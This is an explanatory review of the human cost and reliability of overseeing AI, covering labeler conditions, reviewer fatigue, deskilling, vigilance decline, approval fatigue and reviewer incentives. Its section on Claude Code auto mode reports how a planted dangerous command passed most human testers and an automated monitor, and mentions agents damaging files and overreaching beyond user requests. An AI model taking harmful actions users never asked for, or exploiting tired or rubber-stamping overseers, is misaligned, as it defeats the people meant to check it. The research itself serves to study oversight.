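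The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labeled a tweet. κ was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect this to the university calendar, since deadlines and tests spread the later work over more days. But three people working separately would seldom reach the same tweet within a minute of each other, and this happened with 901 tweets. The students may have sat together and talked, even though the software hid their labels from one another. If so, the early agreement was inflated, and part of the apparent decline came from the students starting to judge independently.

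Labels don't necessarily get worse as annotators work. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, had two annotators each relabel 80 items without telling them the items were repeats. One gave the same label on 61 and the other on 67. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat within each batch, but it rose from 5.6% to 10.0% of that year's papers between two batches labeled on different days. The day or the gap between sessions seems to have mattered more than tiredness within a session. The study had only two annotators and used harmless material, so we can't conclude much more.

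The order of items has a better-established effect. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn) found in three datasets that the previous item can influence the next label. Seeing a poor item could push the next score either up or down. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues) also found that judgments change with the order of the items. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to rate the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise would have.

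If violence works the same way, an ordinary assault may look mild after an hour of reviewing killings. Giving each labeler a different random order would lead them to make such errors on different items, so a majority vote could remove many of them. But random ordering wouldn't help if nearly everything in the queue is violent, because every labeler's standard would shift in the same direction.

Evidence on distress is scarce. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), a small case study, asked annotators whether the content was affecting their mental health, but those answers alone can't show whether distress changes labels. None of these studies varied pay. A designer in Qian and colleagues' study said that workers quickly pick up tasks from people known to pay fairly, which suggests that fair pay helps recruitment but doesn't show whether it improves accuracy.

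Working conditions can clearly change labels, but the measured effects come from timing, task layout and order. The claim that traumatised or underpaid labelers make AI systems less safe is plausible but almost untested.

### The demand to stay neutral

Arroyave Bernal (2024), in *The hidden health dangers of data labeling in AI development*, interviewed labelers in Colombia and found that they worried more about staying neutral than about their mental health. One, who had labeled tweets containing pornographic and disturbing images, believed that anyone who reacted to a message would label it badly. Some labelers were migrants, and some projects involved identifying xenophobic posts. A migrant on such a project might have to read insults about people like themselves, under a quota, and treat their own reaction as a source of error.

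A good argument for neutrality is that the client wants labelers to apply a steady threshold (a "criterion" in signal detection theory), and strong feelings could move it. If the client's rule allows insults but not threats, a labeler who is hurt by an insult and marks it as a threat has made a mistake. The argument is strongest when the rule is clear.

When labelers have to judge whether something is hateful or frightening, their reactions are part of the evidence. Abdulmumin and colleagues make a related point that some disagreement about their tweets reflected real ambiguity between a statement of fact and a criticism. The designer who wanted sensitive workers evidently also thought reactions were useful. The industry therefore relies on strong feelings from some labelers while asking others to feel nothing, and labelers in either group may not know which is wanted.

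Neutrality is also hard to check from outside. A labeler who calmly applies the rules and one who has gone numb may both work at a steady rate without complaint. Repeating items without telling the labelers would show whether each is consistent, but a numb labeler could be consistently wrong. A supervisor would need to include items with agreed correct answers, some disturbing and some that only look disturbing, to find out whether the calm labeler still tells them apart.

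## What does routine AI oversight cost people who see nothing disturbing?

Many people who check AI output read code, exam grades, chat logs or treatment plans, and never have to see a corpse or write abuse. Much of what they read is fine. The studies of them are small or rely on self-report, but most of this evidence comes from people who check AI systems' work, unlike the evidence on drone crews, moderators and labelers.

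### From doing the work to checking it

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an AI assistant. On average, they reported about as much reviewing, testing and debugging as without AI, so checking took up a larger share of their work. Most thought they had become more productive, but their experience of the work got worse, especially how well they could concentrate without interruption and how much mental effort the work took. These engineers mainly used GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. Newer coding agents carry out whole tasks, so the shift towards checking has probably gone further since.

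Checking is tiring partly because the checker didn't make the choices. Someone reviewing a function has to work out why each line is there, which the programmer who wrote it would already know. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who supervise coding agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. One compared the agent's code to someone else's handwriting. Another, who wanted to change something as small as a font size, first spent a long time understanding the code. When a developer asks the agent to fix a mistake, it may change other things too, and the developer then has to review everything again.

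The same work can feel empty because it takes concentration but often lacks the challenge and visible result that make concentrating worthwhile. A programmer who solves a problem sees the program start to work, but a reviewer who spends ten minutes checking correct code leaves it unchanged.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Agents reduced the workload of 83% and made coding more enjoyable for 72%. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, most often understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. Half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and this level of demand, which is possible because an agent can save four hours of typing and leave one hour of hard reading.

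Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks also tended to say that agents had made their work less satisfying. The correlation was moderate (0.34), and some of it may arise only because unhappy people answer every question more negatively.

### Five features of good oversight work

The SMART model condenses decades of organisational psychology research on what makes a job good into five features. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) adapted the model to people who oversee AI. They held four workshops, each with three participants who had graded students in computer science or psychology.

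Participants first had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, and later judged this inefficient. Several felt useless, bored or tired. One looked for answers that didn't deserve the full marks they had received, and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly, and enjoyed the task more.

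The groups then discussed what they would need in order to do the job well, and in a second session they drew their ideal interface on paper. The researchers identified four needs from the recordings: to understand one's role, to understand the AI, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange ideas with colleagues and the AI. They matched these needs to the five features of the SMART model and wrote twelve recommendations for designers.

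| Feature | What it means for an overseer | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | The work takes varied skills and serves a purpose | A separate area shows borderline exams, so the overseer can save students from failing unfairly |
| Mastery | The overseer understands the AI and the role, and gets feedback | After changing the grading scheme, the overseer immediately sees the effect on everyone's grades |
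| Autonomous | The overseer decides when and how to check | Sorting and grouping tools let the overseer choose which answers to review |
| Relational | The overseer has contact with colleagues and the people affected | Overseers post funny student answers on a "Board of Shame" |
| Tolerable | The load is manageable and duties don't conflict | Summary figures for each exercise help the overseer decide where to spend effort |

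Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each exam and kept only a button for finishing the whole task. This would keep overseers from going back to grading every exam. This design suits spot checks, but it can't work for an approval gate that requires separate approval of every decision.

The five features come from the older model, and the workshops mainly supplied examples. Autonomy and tolerable demands weren't among the four needs that participants expressed, though some said they would finish the checking at weekends if they had to. A 20-minute task can't show what months of checking do to someone. Nobody tested whether the paper interfaces would make overseers happier or help them catch more errors.

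### Eight tutors over three months

Faas and colleagues spent a semester following all eight tutors who reviewed chats between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, which was long enough for the tutors to tire of the work. The tutors also taught weekly tutorials and graded exercises. A researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings, and the tutors filled in four questionnaires and attended workshops after six and twelve weeks. The researchers changed the interface in week 9, which left about three weeks to see whether the changes helped.

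The tutors' main complaint was reading similar conversations over and over without knowing whether their comments made any difference. They called the work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". They found some chats too long and some decisions hard, but they generally considered the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how to do it. One tutor objected to the work being "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", rather than to the time it took. This tutor had taken the job to help students, and reviewing an AI system didn't feel like part of it.

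One tutor described commenting on the assistant's mistakes as "a dopamine hit", and others liked learning from the chats. But tutors mentioned the oversight task less in their weekly meetings as the semester went on, which looks like disengagement.

In the questionnaires, tutors rated oversight as about as stimulating as tutoring, even though they called it boring in the workshops. The wording may explain the difference, because the questions were about whether the task took a lot of thinking, a variety of skills, and solving problems with no obvious answer. Someone can think hard about whether a chatbot gave away too much of a solution and still find the work boring after forty chats.

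The researchers made six changes, each meant to support at least one of the five features.

| Change | What it did | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation Filter | Let tutors pick chats by length and other criteria | Yes; tutors could concentrate on interesting chats, but the work stayed repetitive |
| Peer Sharing | Let tutors post a chat with a comment for the others | Yes; it created "a sense of community" |
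| Feedback Inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | Partly; they valued it but wanted it more often |
| AI Behaviour Change | Rewrote the assistant's standing instructions once, based on tutors' comments | Partly; it gave the task more purpose, but tutors wanted continuing changes |
| Student Messaging | Let tutors write to a student | Partly; they could correct specific problems, but the student was anonymous and couldn't reply |
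| Save-For-Later | Let tutors set a chat aside | A little; there was no hurry, but one tutor used it to collect chats to discuss with colleagues |

After the changes, ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. Although tutors had praised Peer Sharing in the workshop, seven of them rated the task as giving them the same or less connection with other people than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that having some contact made tutors notice how little they had. That could be right, but it's hard to rule out that the feature simply had little effect.

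Tutors' doubts about their impact never went away, partly because they were justified. The assistant was updated only once, and nothing tutors wrote after that changed anything during the study. A livelier interface might have made them feel more influential, but the feeling would have been false, as with the pseudo-choices in the delivery drone experiment.

Tutors also had no agreed standard for a good answer. One tutor noticed a problem in one chat and its opposite in another, and several wanted common guidance. If one tutor wants longer hints and another wants shorter ones, the assistant can't follow both, so at least one of them will see no result. Faas and colleagues point out that an interface can help tutors discuss a standard but can't supply one. Someone in charge of the course has to decide how the assistant should behave.

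Eight people are enough to discover a problem but too few to estimate how common it is. Even if one overseer in five found such work unbearable, a group of eight would include none of them about 17% of the time. All eight worked on the same course, and most were young. There was no comparison group, and the six changes took effect together just before the end of the semester, when the tutors' own coursework was getting heavier, so the effect of each change can't be separated from the effects of the others or of the time of semester. The team also used its own five features both to design the changes and to sort what tutors said, so finding all five only weakly confirms the framework. The study also didn't measure whether bored tutors overlooked more bad answers.

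### The "brain fry" survey

A larger survey is less specific about oversight. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, a Harvard Business Review article by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, reports on 1,488 US workers at large companies. The researchers came from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside.

According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of AI users said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. The rate was highest in marketing, at about 26%, compared with 18% among software developers. A single episode was enough to count, and the question covered using AI as well as overseeing it, so the 14% figure is not the share of workers who are fatigued now or the rate among overseers.

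The survey also made two comparisons, which are easy to run together:

| Who the researchers compared | Reported difference |
|---|---|
| People with brain fry and people without it | 11% more minor errors, 39% more major errors and 33% more decision fatigue |
| People who do a lot of AI oversight and people who do little | 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload |

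UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, gives the figures on errors and decision fatigue, and Rogelberg's *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (2026) gives those on oversight. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* explains that minor errors are easy to correct, while major ones have serious consequences, for instance for safety. The oversight comparison is the relevant one for overseers, and it doesn't include errors. The survey therefore suggests that oversight is tiring and that tired people report more mistakes, but it doesn't directly connect oversight with mistakes.

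Even the link between fatigue and mistakes is uncertain, because respondents reported their own errors and nobody counted them. Mentally tired people may overlook their mistakes, or remember a bad week and assume they made many. At most about 210 respondents reported brain fry, and major errors are presumably rare, so the 39% could depend on a small number of people. The survey also took place at a single point in time. Someone with a demanding job may have more AI tools to manage and more chances to make a costly mistake, without either causing the other.

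BCG's business is another reason for caution. The firm advises companies on adopting AI, and it recommends redesigning jobs and training managers to prevent brain fry. It therefore has a commercial interest in finding that the problem appears when companies introduce AI badly and shrinks when they introduce it well. The figures may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the survey before anyone relies on them.

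However, workers who used AI to take over routine or repetitive tasks had less burnout, though not necessarily less mental fatigue, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. The researchers explain that burnout questionnaires mostly ask about physical and emotional exhaustion, while mental fatigue comes from overtaxing attention and working memory. A company that monitors only burnout would therefore miss workers who are less burned out but still mentally fatigued.

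The finding also helps explain the tutors' experience. The AI assistant took over conversations with students, which tutors enjoyed, and created a repetitive task for them. AI that fills in forms and leaves people the difficult cases does roughly the opposite. But even when AI removes drudgery, employers or workers may fill the time saved with more work. Rogelberg describes an eight-month Berkeley-led study of a 200-person technology company, in which AI tools increased employees' workload and burnout.

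### Rusting skills

People may recover from fatigue after a night's sleep, but regaining lost skill takes longer. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year at a North American hospital system that had started using AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. The software proposes how much radiation each part of the body should receive, and clinicians review and adjust the plan. The researchers worked with 42 staff through interviews, workshops and 52 sessions in which people thought aloud as they used the system.

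By the hospital's own measures, the AI software made planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But one dosimetrist, a specialist who designs radiation treatment plans, used to make three or four versions by hand and now often stopped after one or two because the AI's plan looked good enough. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He said he used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now did so less often. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists in the study said they had become slower at planning by hand.

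Ehsan and colleagues call this "demonstrable deskilling", which is too strong. During a workshop, they asked a couple of staff to make a plan without AI. The staff took longer than they used to, but the comparison was informal and had no control group. Someone who plans more slowly by hand also isn't necessarily a worse overseer. The slowness clearly matters if the software breaks down. It matters more if clinicians learn to recognise bad plans by making plans by hand, which is plausible, but the study didn't measure how many bad plans clinicians approved.

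If that is how they learn, newcomers are most at risk. A dosimetrist who starts out approving the AI's plans may never develop the intuition the oncologist risked losing, and wouldn't notice its absence. Some experienced staff took their own precautions. One made at least one plan a week without AI, and another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues guessed what the software would propose and the winner got a free coffee.

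### Lost meaning

The same clinicians worried about what their profession was becoming, and some feared ending up as "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers". They still made difficult decisions, so this fear was partly about the future. But people who expect their expertise to become worthless may stop putting effort into it.

Some software developers say AI has made their work less enjoyable. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how developers discuss poor AI-generated code, quotes one who enjoyed writing code and saw no benefit in replacing an hour of it with an hour of cleaning up after AI. It also quotes a complaint that bad AI code lacks the "pieces of brilliance" that colleagues' bad code can contain. Such discussions probably attract unhappy developers. Most respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey enjoyed coding more with agents, which suggests that the unhappy developers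 are a minority.

Others don't mind the distance from the code. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed imagined treating the code as a black box, letting the AI regenerate it whenever requirements changed, and reviewing only the tests. That may be a better job for someone who cares about the finished product, but someone who loves writing code would lose their reason for doing it.

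*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) describes a possible result, a "hollow orchestrator" who still has a developer's job and approves changes but no longer understands them. Each month the AI writes and reviews more of the code, while the developer's judgment doesn't improve. The developer loses both skill and meaning by handing over this work, because the tasks that build judgment are often the ones people find meaningful.

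Nobody has counted hollow orchestrators, the developers who approve AI-written code they can't explain. A questionnaire would probably miss many of them, because the code still works and they may feel productive. A better test would be to pick a change a developer approved last week and ask them what it does.

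## Why do approvals stop catching errors?

Tired developers and bored tutors may check less carefully, but people also miss errors when they are rested and willing to check, especially if errors are rare. Most research on this was done in laboratories or with drone crews, though one large experiment tested how people approve an AI agent's actions.

### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected fewer targets the longer they watched, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts. To study the problem, he had participants watch a single hand move around a blank clock face in small, regular jumps and respond when it occasionally jumped twice as far. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* notes that detection fell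 markedly within the first 30 minutes.

People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they monitor for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists air traffic control, nuclear power plants, security cameras and baggage screening among the workplaces where this occurs. The decrement can occur even when people can correct their answers.

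Approval fatigue is an overseer's growing tendency to click "approve" without reading as requests accumulate. It resembles the vigilance decrement, but the two may not have the same cause. An overseer at an approval gate misses an error by approving the request, whereas Mackworth's volunteers missed a signal by doing nothing.

### Exhausted, bored or saving effort?

According to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, the predominant explanation for declining vigilance is that monitoring is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than they can recover. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites experiments in which vigilance declined more during more demanding tasks, and others in which lack of sleep made the decline worse.

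The rival view is that monitoring demands too little of people. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes theories in which people start to respond automatically because the task doesn't occupy them. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* distinguishes two versions of this view. In one, people slip into a mindless state and think less overall. In the other, they think about unrelated things, such as dinner or an argument at home.

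People may also save effort because looking harder rarely brings any benefit. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that the prospect of money can reduce the decline in vigilance. This counts against the simplest depletion theory, because money can't restore attention that has been used up, though people might keep some in reserve. The finding doesn't show whether boredom or saving effort causes the decline, because a reward should help with both.

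Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, write that researchers still disagree about the cause after more than 75 years. The cause matters in practice because a break should help a depleted overseer, but one who has concluded that checking is pointless will probably keep approving afterwards.

### Predator crews before and after a shift

Drone crews do a comparable job. In *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, Thompson, Lopez and colleagues (2006) tested 28 people (pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff) at a base in Nevada before and after shifts on real missions for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In the vigilance test, they had to react as fast as possible whenever a signal appeared.

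| Measure | Change from the start to the end of a shift |
|---|---|
| Average reaction time | 10.9% slower |
| Slowest tenth of reactions | 17.8% slower |
| Lapses (reactions over half a second) | No significant change |
| Correct answers per minute in mental arithmetic | 5.1% fewer |
| Mood | Less vigour, more fatigue and confusion; no change in tension, depression or anger |

At the start of a shift, the crews reacted about as fast as rested pilots in another study, although their mood was already worse. Crews on the night shift slowed down most. General tiredness seems to explain the differences in performance better than lapses of attention, the explanation Thompson and colleagues gave. Lapses didn't increase significantly during a shift, and even the fastest reactions became 7.1% slower.

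Two-thirds of the crew members were at least moderately bored, including 92% of the pilots. Crew members who found the work more boring reacted more slowly. But they were already slower before the shift began, and boredom didn't predict how much anyone slowed down during it.

If a normal reaction takes a quarter of a second, a 10.9% delay adds about 27 milliseconds, which hardly matters to someone deciding whether to approve a strike. The tests can indicate lower alertness, but they don't show whether crews missed anything on the video. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the decline may come simply from being awake longer.

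### Four hours in a simulator

In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) tracked accuracy within a session. Twenty-two soldiers, none of them recruited as drone operators, watched a map in a drone simulator for two two-hour blocks with a 15-minute break between them. They pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy symbol appeared. One block had four such events a minute and the other had 19.

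In the quiet block, accuracy was about 92% in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% for the remaining hour and a half. In the busy block, accuracy averaged about 91% and did not decline significantly.

This favours boredom over depletion, since 19 events a minute should use up more attention than four. But when the researchers analysed accuracy in both blocks together, they found no significant effect, and on a second day of testing, accuracy in the busy block declined after the first 15 minutes. The results on speed are also unclear, because the text describes reactions as slower in the quiet block but gives averages of 1.05 seconds for that block and 1.45 seconds for the busy one, so either the description or the figures are reversed.

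Even the quiet block had an event every 15 seconds, but an overseer may wait hours for the next real error. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) came closer to that pace by having participants supervise simulated drones for four hours, with the system needing their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Each person looked after four drones, chose areas to search, labelled targets as hostile or friendly and ordered strikes on the hostile ones, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*. The researchers filmed the participants to see when they turned away from the screen.

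On average, participants were distracted almost half the time. The top performer paid attention for most of the session, but four of the five top performers were distracted more than a third of the time. The second-best performer came within 1% of the top score by regularly switching back to the task just long enough to help the automation.

According to the paper's abstract, this person was distracted for almost a third of the session. A follow-up by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, reports about 45%, and 10% for the top performer. The 45% figure fits better, because if the top performer was distracted only 10% of the time, the other four must all have been distracted for more than a third of it.

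So distraction doesn't necessarily ruin performance if people look back at the right moments. This helps less at an approval gate, where a dangerous request may look like the 40 harmless ones before it, giving the reviewer no cue to concentrate. Mkrtchyan and colleagues also report that people with lower vigilance did worse overall in the earlier study.

Distraction also varied greatly between groups. In the follow-up, nine MIT students were distracted only 12% of the time in a similar simulation. A questionnaire rated them as unusually resistant to boredom, and the best performer won a $250 gift card. A company that tests a monitoring job on keen volunteers could badly underestimate how distracted its staff will be.

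### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even a fully alert overseer has a reason to miss more errors when they are rare. Signal detection theory shows why. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and considers a miss and a needless rejection equally bad. If a share p of the proposals is wrong, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

and the reviewer catches a share Φ(d′/2 − c) of the errors, where Φ is the reverse of the z function and turns standard deviations back into a share. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, this gives:

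| Proposals that are wrong | Best criterion | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% |
| 2% | 1.95 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 3.45 | Under 1% |

The reviewer is equally perceptive in every row. When only one proposal in 50 is wrong, a slightly suspicious one is still probably fine, so the reviewer needs much stronger evidence to justify rejecting it.

The result changes if a miss is worse than a needless rejection. If it is 49 times as bad, the best criterion at an error rate of 2% goes back to 0, and the reviewer again catches 84% of the errors. But the reviewer then also rejects about 16% of the correct proposals, or 157 out of 980. An employer who complains about every needless rejection is in effect encouraging reviewers to miss more errors.

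Hardly anyone does this calculation at work, but people learn from experience that "approve" is nearly always the right answer. Psychologists call the resulting rise in misses the prevalence effect, and have found it in simulated baggage screening.

### Reliable machines invite less checking

A reliable AI system rarely makes errors, and it gives its answer before the person has formed their own. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study of automation bias in mammogram reading, in which inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Without a suggestion, they would presumably have scored in between. Advice that is usually right can therefore improve overall accuracy while making its own errors harder to catch.

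The Israeli soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* showed no sign of automation bias, but they made only a handful of decisions. An overseer who has checked 500 correct recommendations has repeatedly seen checking achieve little.

Over months, reliability can also wear down the skill that checking needs. *The Institutional Window* models this with four quantities: the share h of cases in which a person stays actively engaged, the AI's failure rate π, the skill φ that an engaged person gains from each failure, and the skill γ that a disengaged person loses with each case. Skill holds steady only if

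h ≥ γ / (φπ + γ).

Suppose a person gains ten times as much skill from one AI failure as they lose by passively accepting one case. To maintain their skill, they must stay engaged in half of all cases if the AI fails 10% of the time, and in 91% if it fails 1% of the time. These numbers depend on guesses about learning, and people may also learn from checking correct answers. But in the model, the required share still rises as failures become rarer, unless people learn as much from a correct answer as from a failure. This loss of skill would fit the oncologist's remark that his intuition was rusting.

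### One dangerous command

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to approval fatigue and that users accepted 93% of the requests. In auto mode, an AI model checks the agent's actions instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

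Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment the company ran before making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was under test. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

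Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The post also says how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers would have added little as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

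Testers also did worse as sessions got longer. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rejection rate stayed flat.

The drop from 17% to 5% is large, but by a rough estimate it accounts for only about 4% of the misses. If all testers had caught the command at the early rate, about 874 would still have approved it, compared with the 910 who did. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

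The experiment doesn't show whether testers missed the danger or noticed it and approved anyway, because the post doesn't include how many harmless requests they rejected. If they rejected 3%, as Claude Code's ordinary users do, they would have been both poor at spotting danger (a d′ of about 0.8) and very reluctant to reject (a criterion of about 1.5).

### How far can we trust the experiment?

The setting was artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything, so people protecting their own files might do better. But people usually take more care when they know they're being evaluated, so real users might do worse.

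The testers' level of expertise is also unclear. They are "professional testers" in the post but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, as reproduced in Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This matters because someone who can't read shell commands would approve a dangerous one even if they were alert.

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and it says that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they were ones the automated check was especially likely to catch. Auto mode missed 17% of the 52 real cases of Claude overreaching in an earlier Anthropic test. The company said then that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and it still recommends that people review changes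 to those systems themselves.

Willison, an independent developer, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. He adds that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because an AI model graded the harm, users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions aren't a random sample. If auto mode triggered more false alarms, for example, the share of its flagged sessions that were harmful would look lower.

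Even allowing for these problems, a true detection rate near 100% is not believable. A careful developer working on a live database would probably do better than 13.6%, but nobody has measured how much better.

### Why miss it early in a session?

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of single permission requests. The same people can evidently be critical when they have something substantial to judge. But the gap doesn't measure vigilance, because a user may reject a safe plan when they want a different design, and most single requests are probably harmless.

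Plans also describe what the agent intends to do, while a permission request may show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 31 of them, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains, so even rested and suspicious users would have trouble judging it.

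In 80 of the reports, users had allowed actions to run without a prompt. The paper attributes this to decision fatigue, since the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. But users may also turn prompts off deliberately to save time, perhaps on their first morning, before fatigue sets in. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

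Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make people much more careful about approving an agent's actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among less careful reviewers, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code, so a careful code review may not reveal the damage.

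Knowing about the dangers didn't help either. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action. All of these answers are self-reported, so perhaps people who know the risks are more honest about their habits. But the results don't support the idea that warning people about AI errors is enough to make them check.

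Work pressure may also explain hasty approvals, even early in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, and not necessarily from greater trust in the agent. A developer with a noon deadline may approve the first request of the day as quickly as the fiftieth.

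### Paying people to stay vigilant

An overseer who could catch every error still needs a reason to look for them. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that providing this reason gets more expensive as AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton summarises their argument, and Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalise the mathematics in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

In the model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer chooses how much effort to put into checking it. With more effort, the reviewer catches a larger share q of the errors, so the final decision is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q). The employer can't see the effort and pays the reviewer based on whether final decisions are right.

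Suppose a small fraction p of the AI's proposals are wrong. A careful check catches every error but takes effort worth $0.50 to the reviewer, while approving unread takes no effort and catches none. If the employer pays a bonus B for each correct decision, a careful reviewer gains B − $0.50 per proposal and a careless one gains (1 − p)B on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the reviewer only if the bonus is at least $0.50/p.

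| AI error rate | Smallest sufficient bonus | Bonuses for 1,000 proposals | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $5,000 | 100 | $50 |
| 1% | $50 | $50,000 | 10 | $5,000 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $500,000 | 1 | $500,000 |

The reviewer's effort is worth only $500 in every row. Nearly all the rest of the money goes to the reviewer for decisions the AI would have got right alone.

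Yin and colleagues prove that for any simple bonus of this kind, the necessary pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p, even if the employer checks only a random sample of decisions. More complex schemes, such as a prize for a perfect month, might slow the growth, but if pay depends only on accuracy, the necessary amount must still rise without limit as p approaches zero.

The model assumes that people check only for bonuses, but a radiologist may also care about patients, and a pilot doesn't want to crash. Knowledge at Wharton asserts that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the model can't prove this because it leaves those norms out. It does explain why someone who isn't tired might approve unread proposals from the first hour. Reviewers may also misjudge how good the AI is, which is the subject of *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026).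 A reviewer who thinks the AI errs in 0.1% of cases when the true rate is 1% would need ten times the bonus to bother checking, compared with one who knows the true rate.

If an AI improves, its reviewers can become less vigilant without letting more errors through. When the AI errs in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches nine errors in ten, one error gets through per 100 proposals. The same number gets through when the AI errs in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches none. But the second reviewer contributes nothing and may still get the blame for the error.

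The employer could instead pay only for errors that the reviewer catches. If the AI's error rate is 1%, paying $50 per catch would cost an average of $0.50 per proposal. At 0.1%, the employer would have to pay $500 per catch to keep the same average. The reviewer would then check about 1,000 proposals for each payment, and few people would want to live on such an irregular income.

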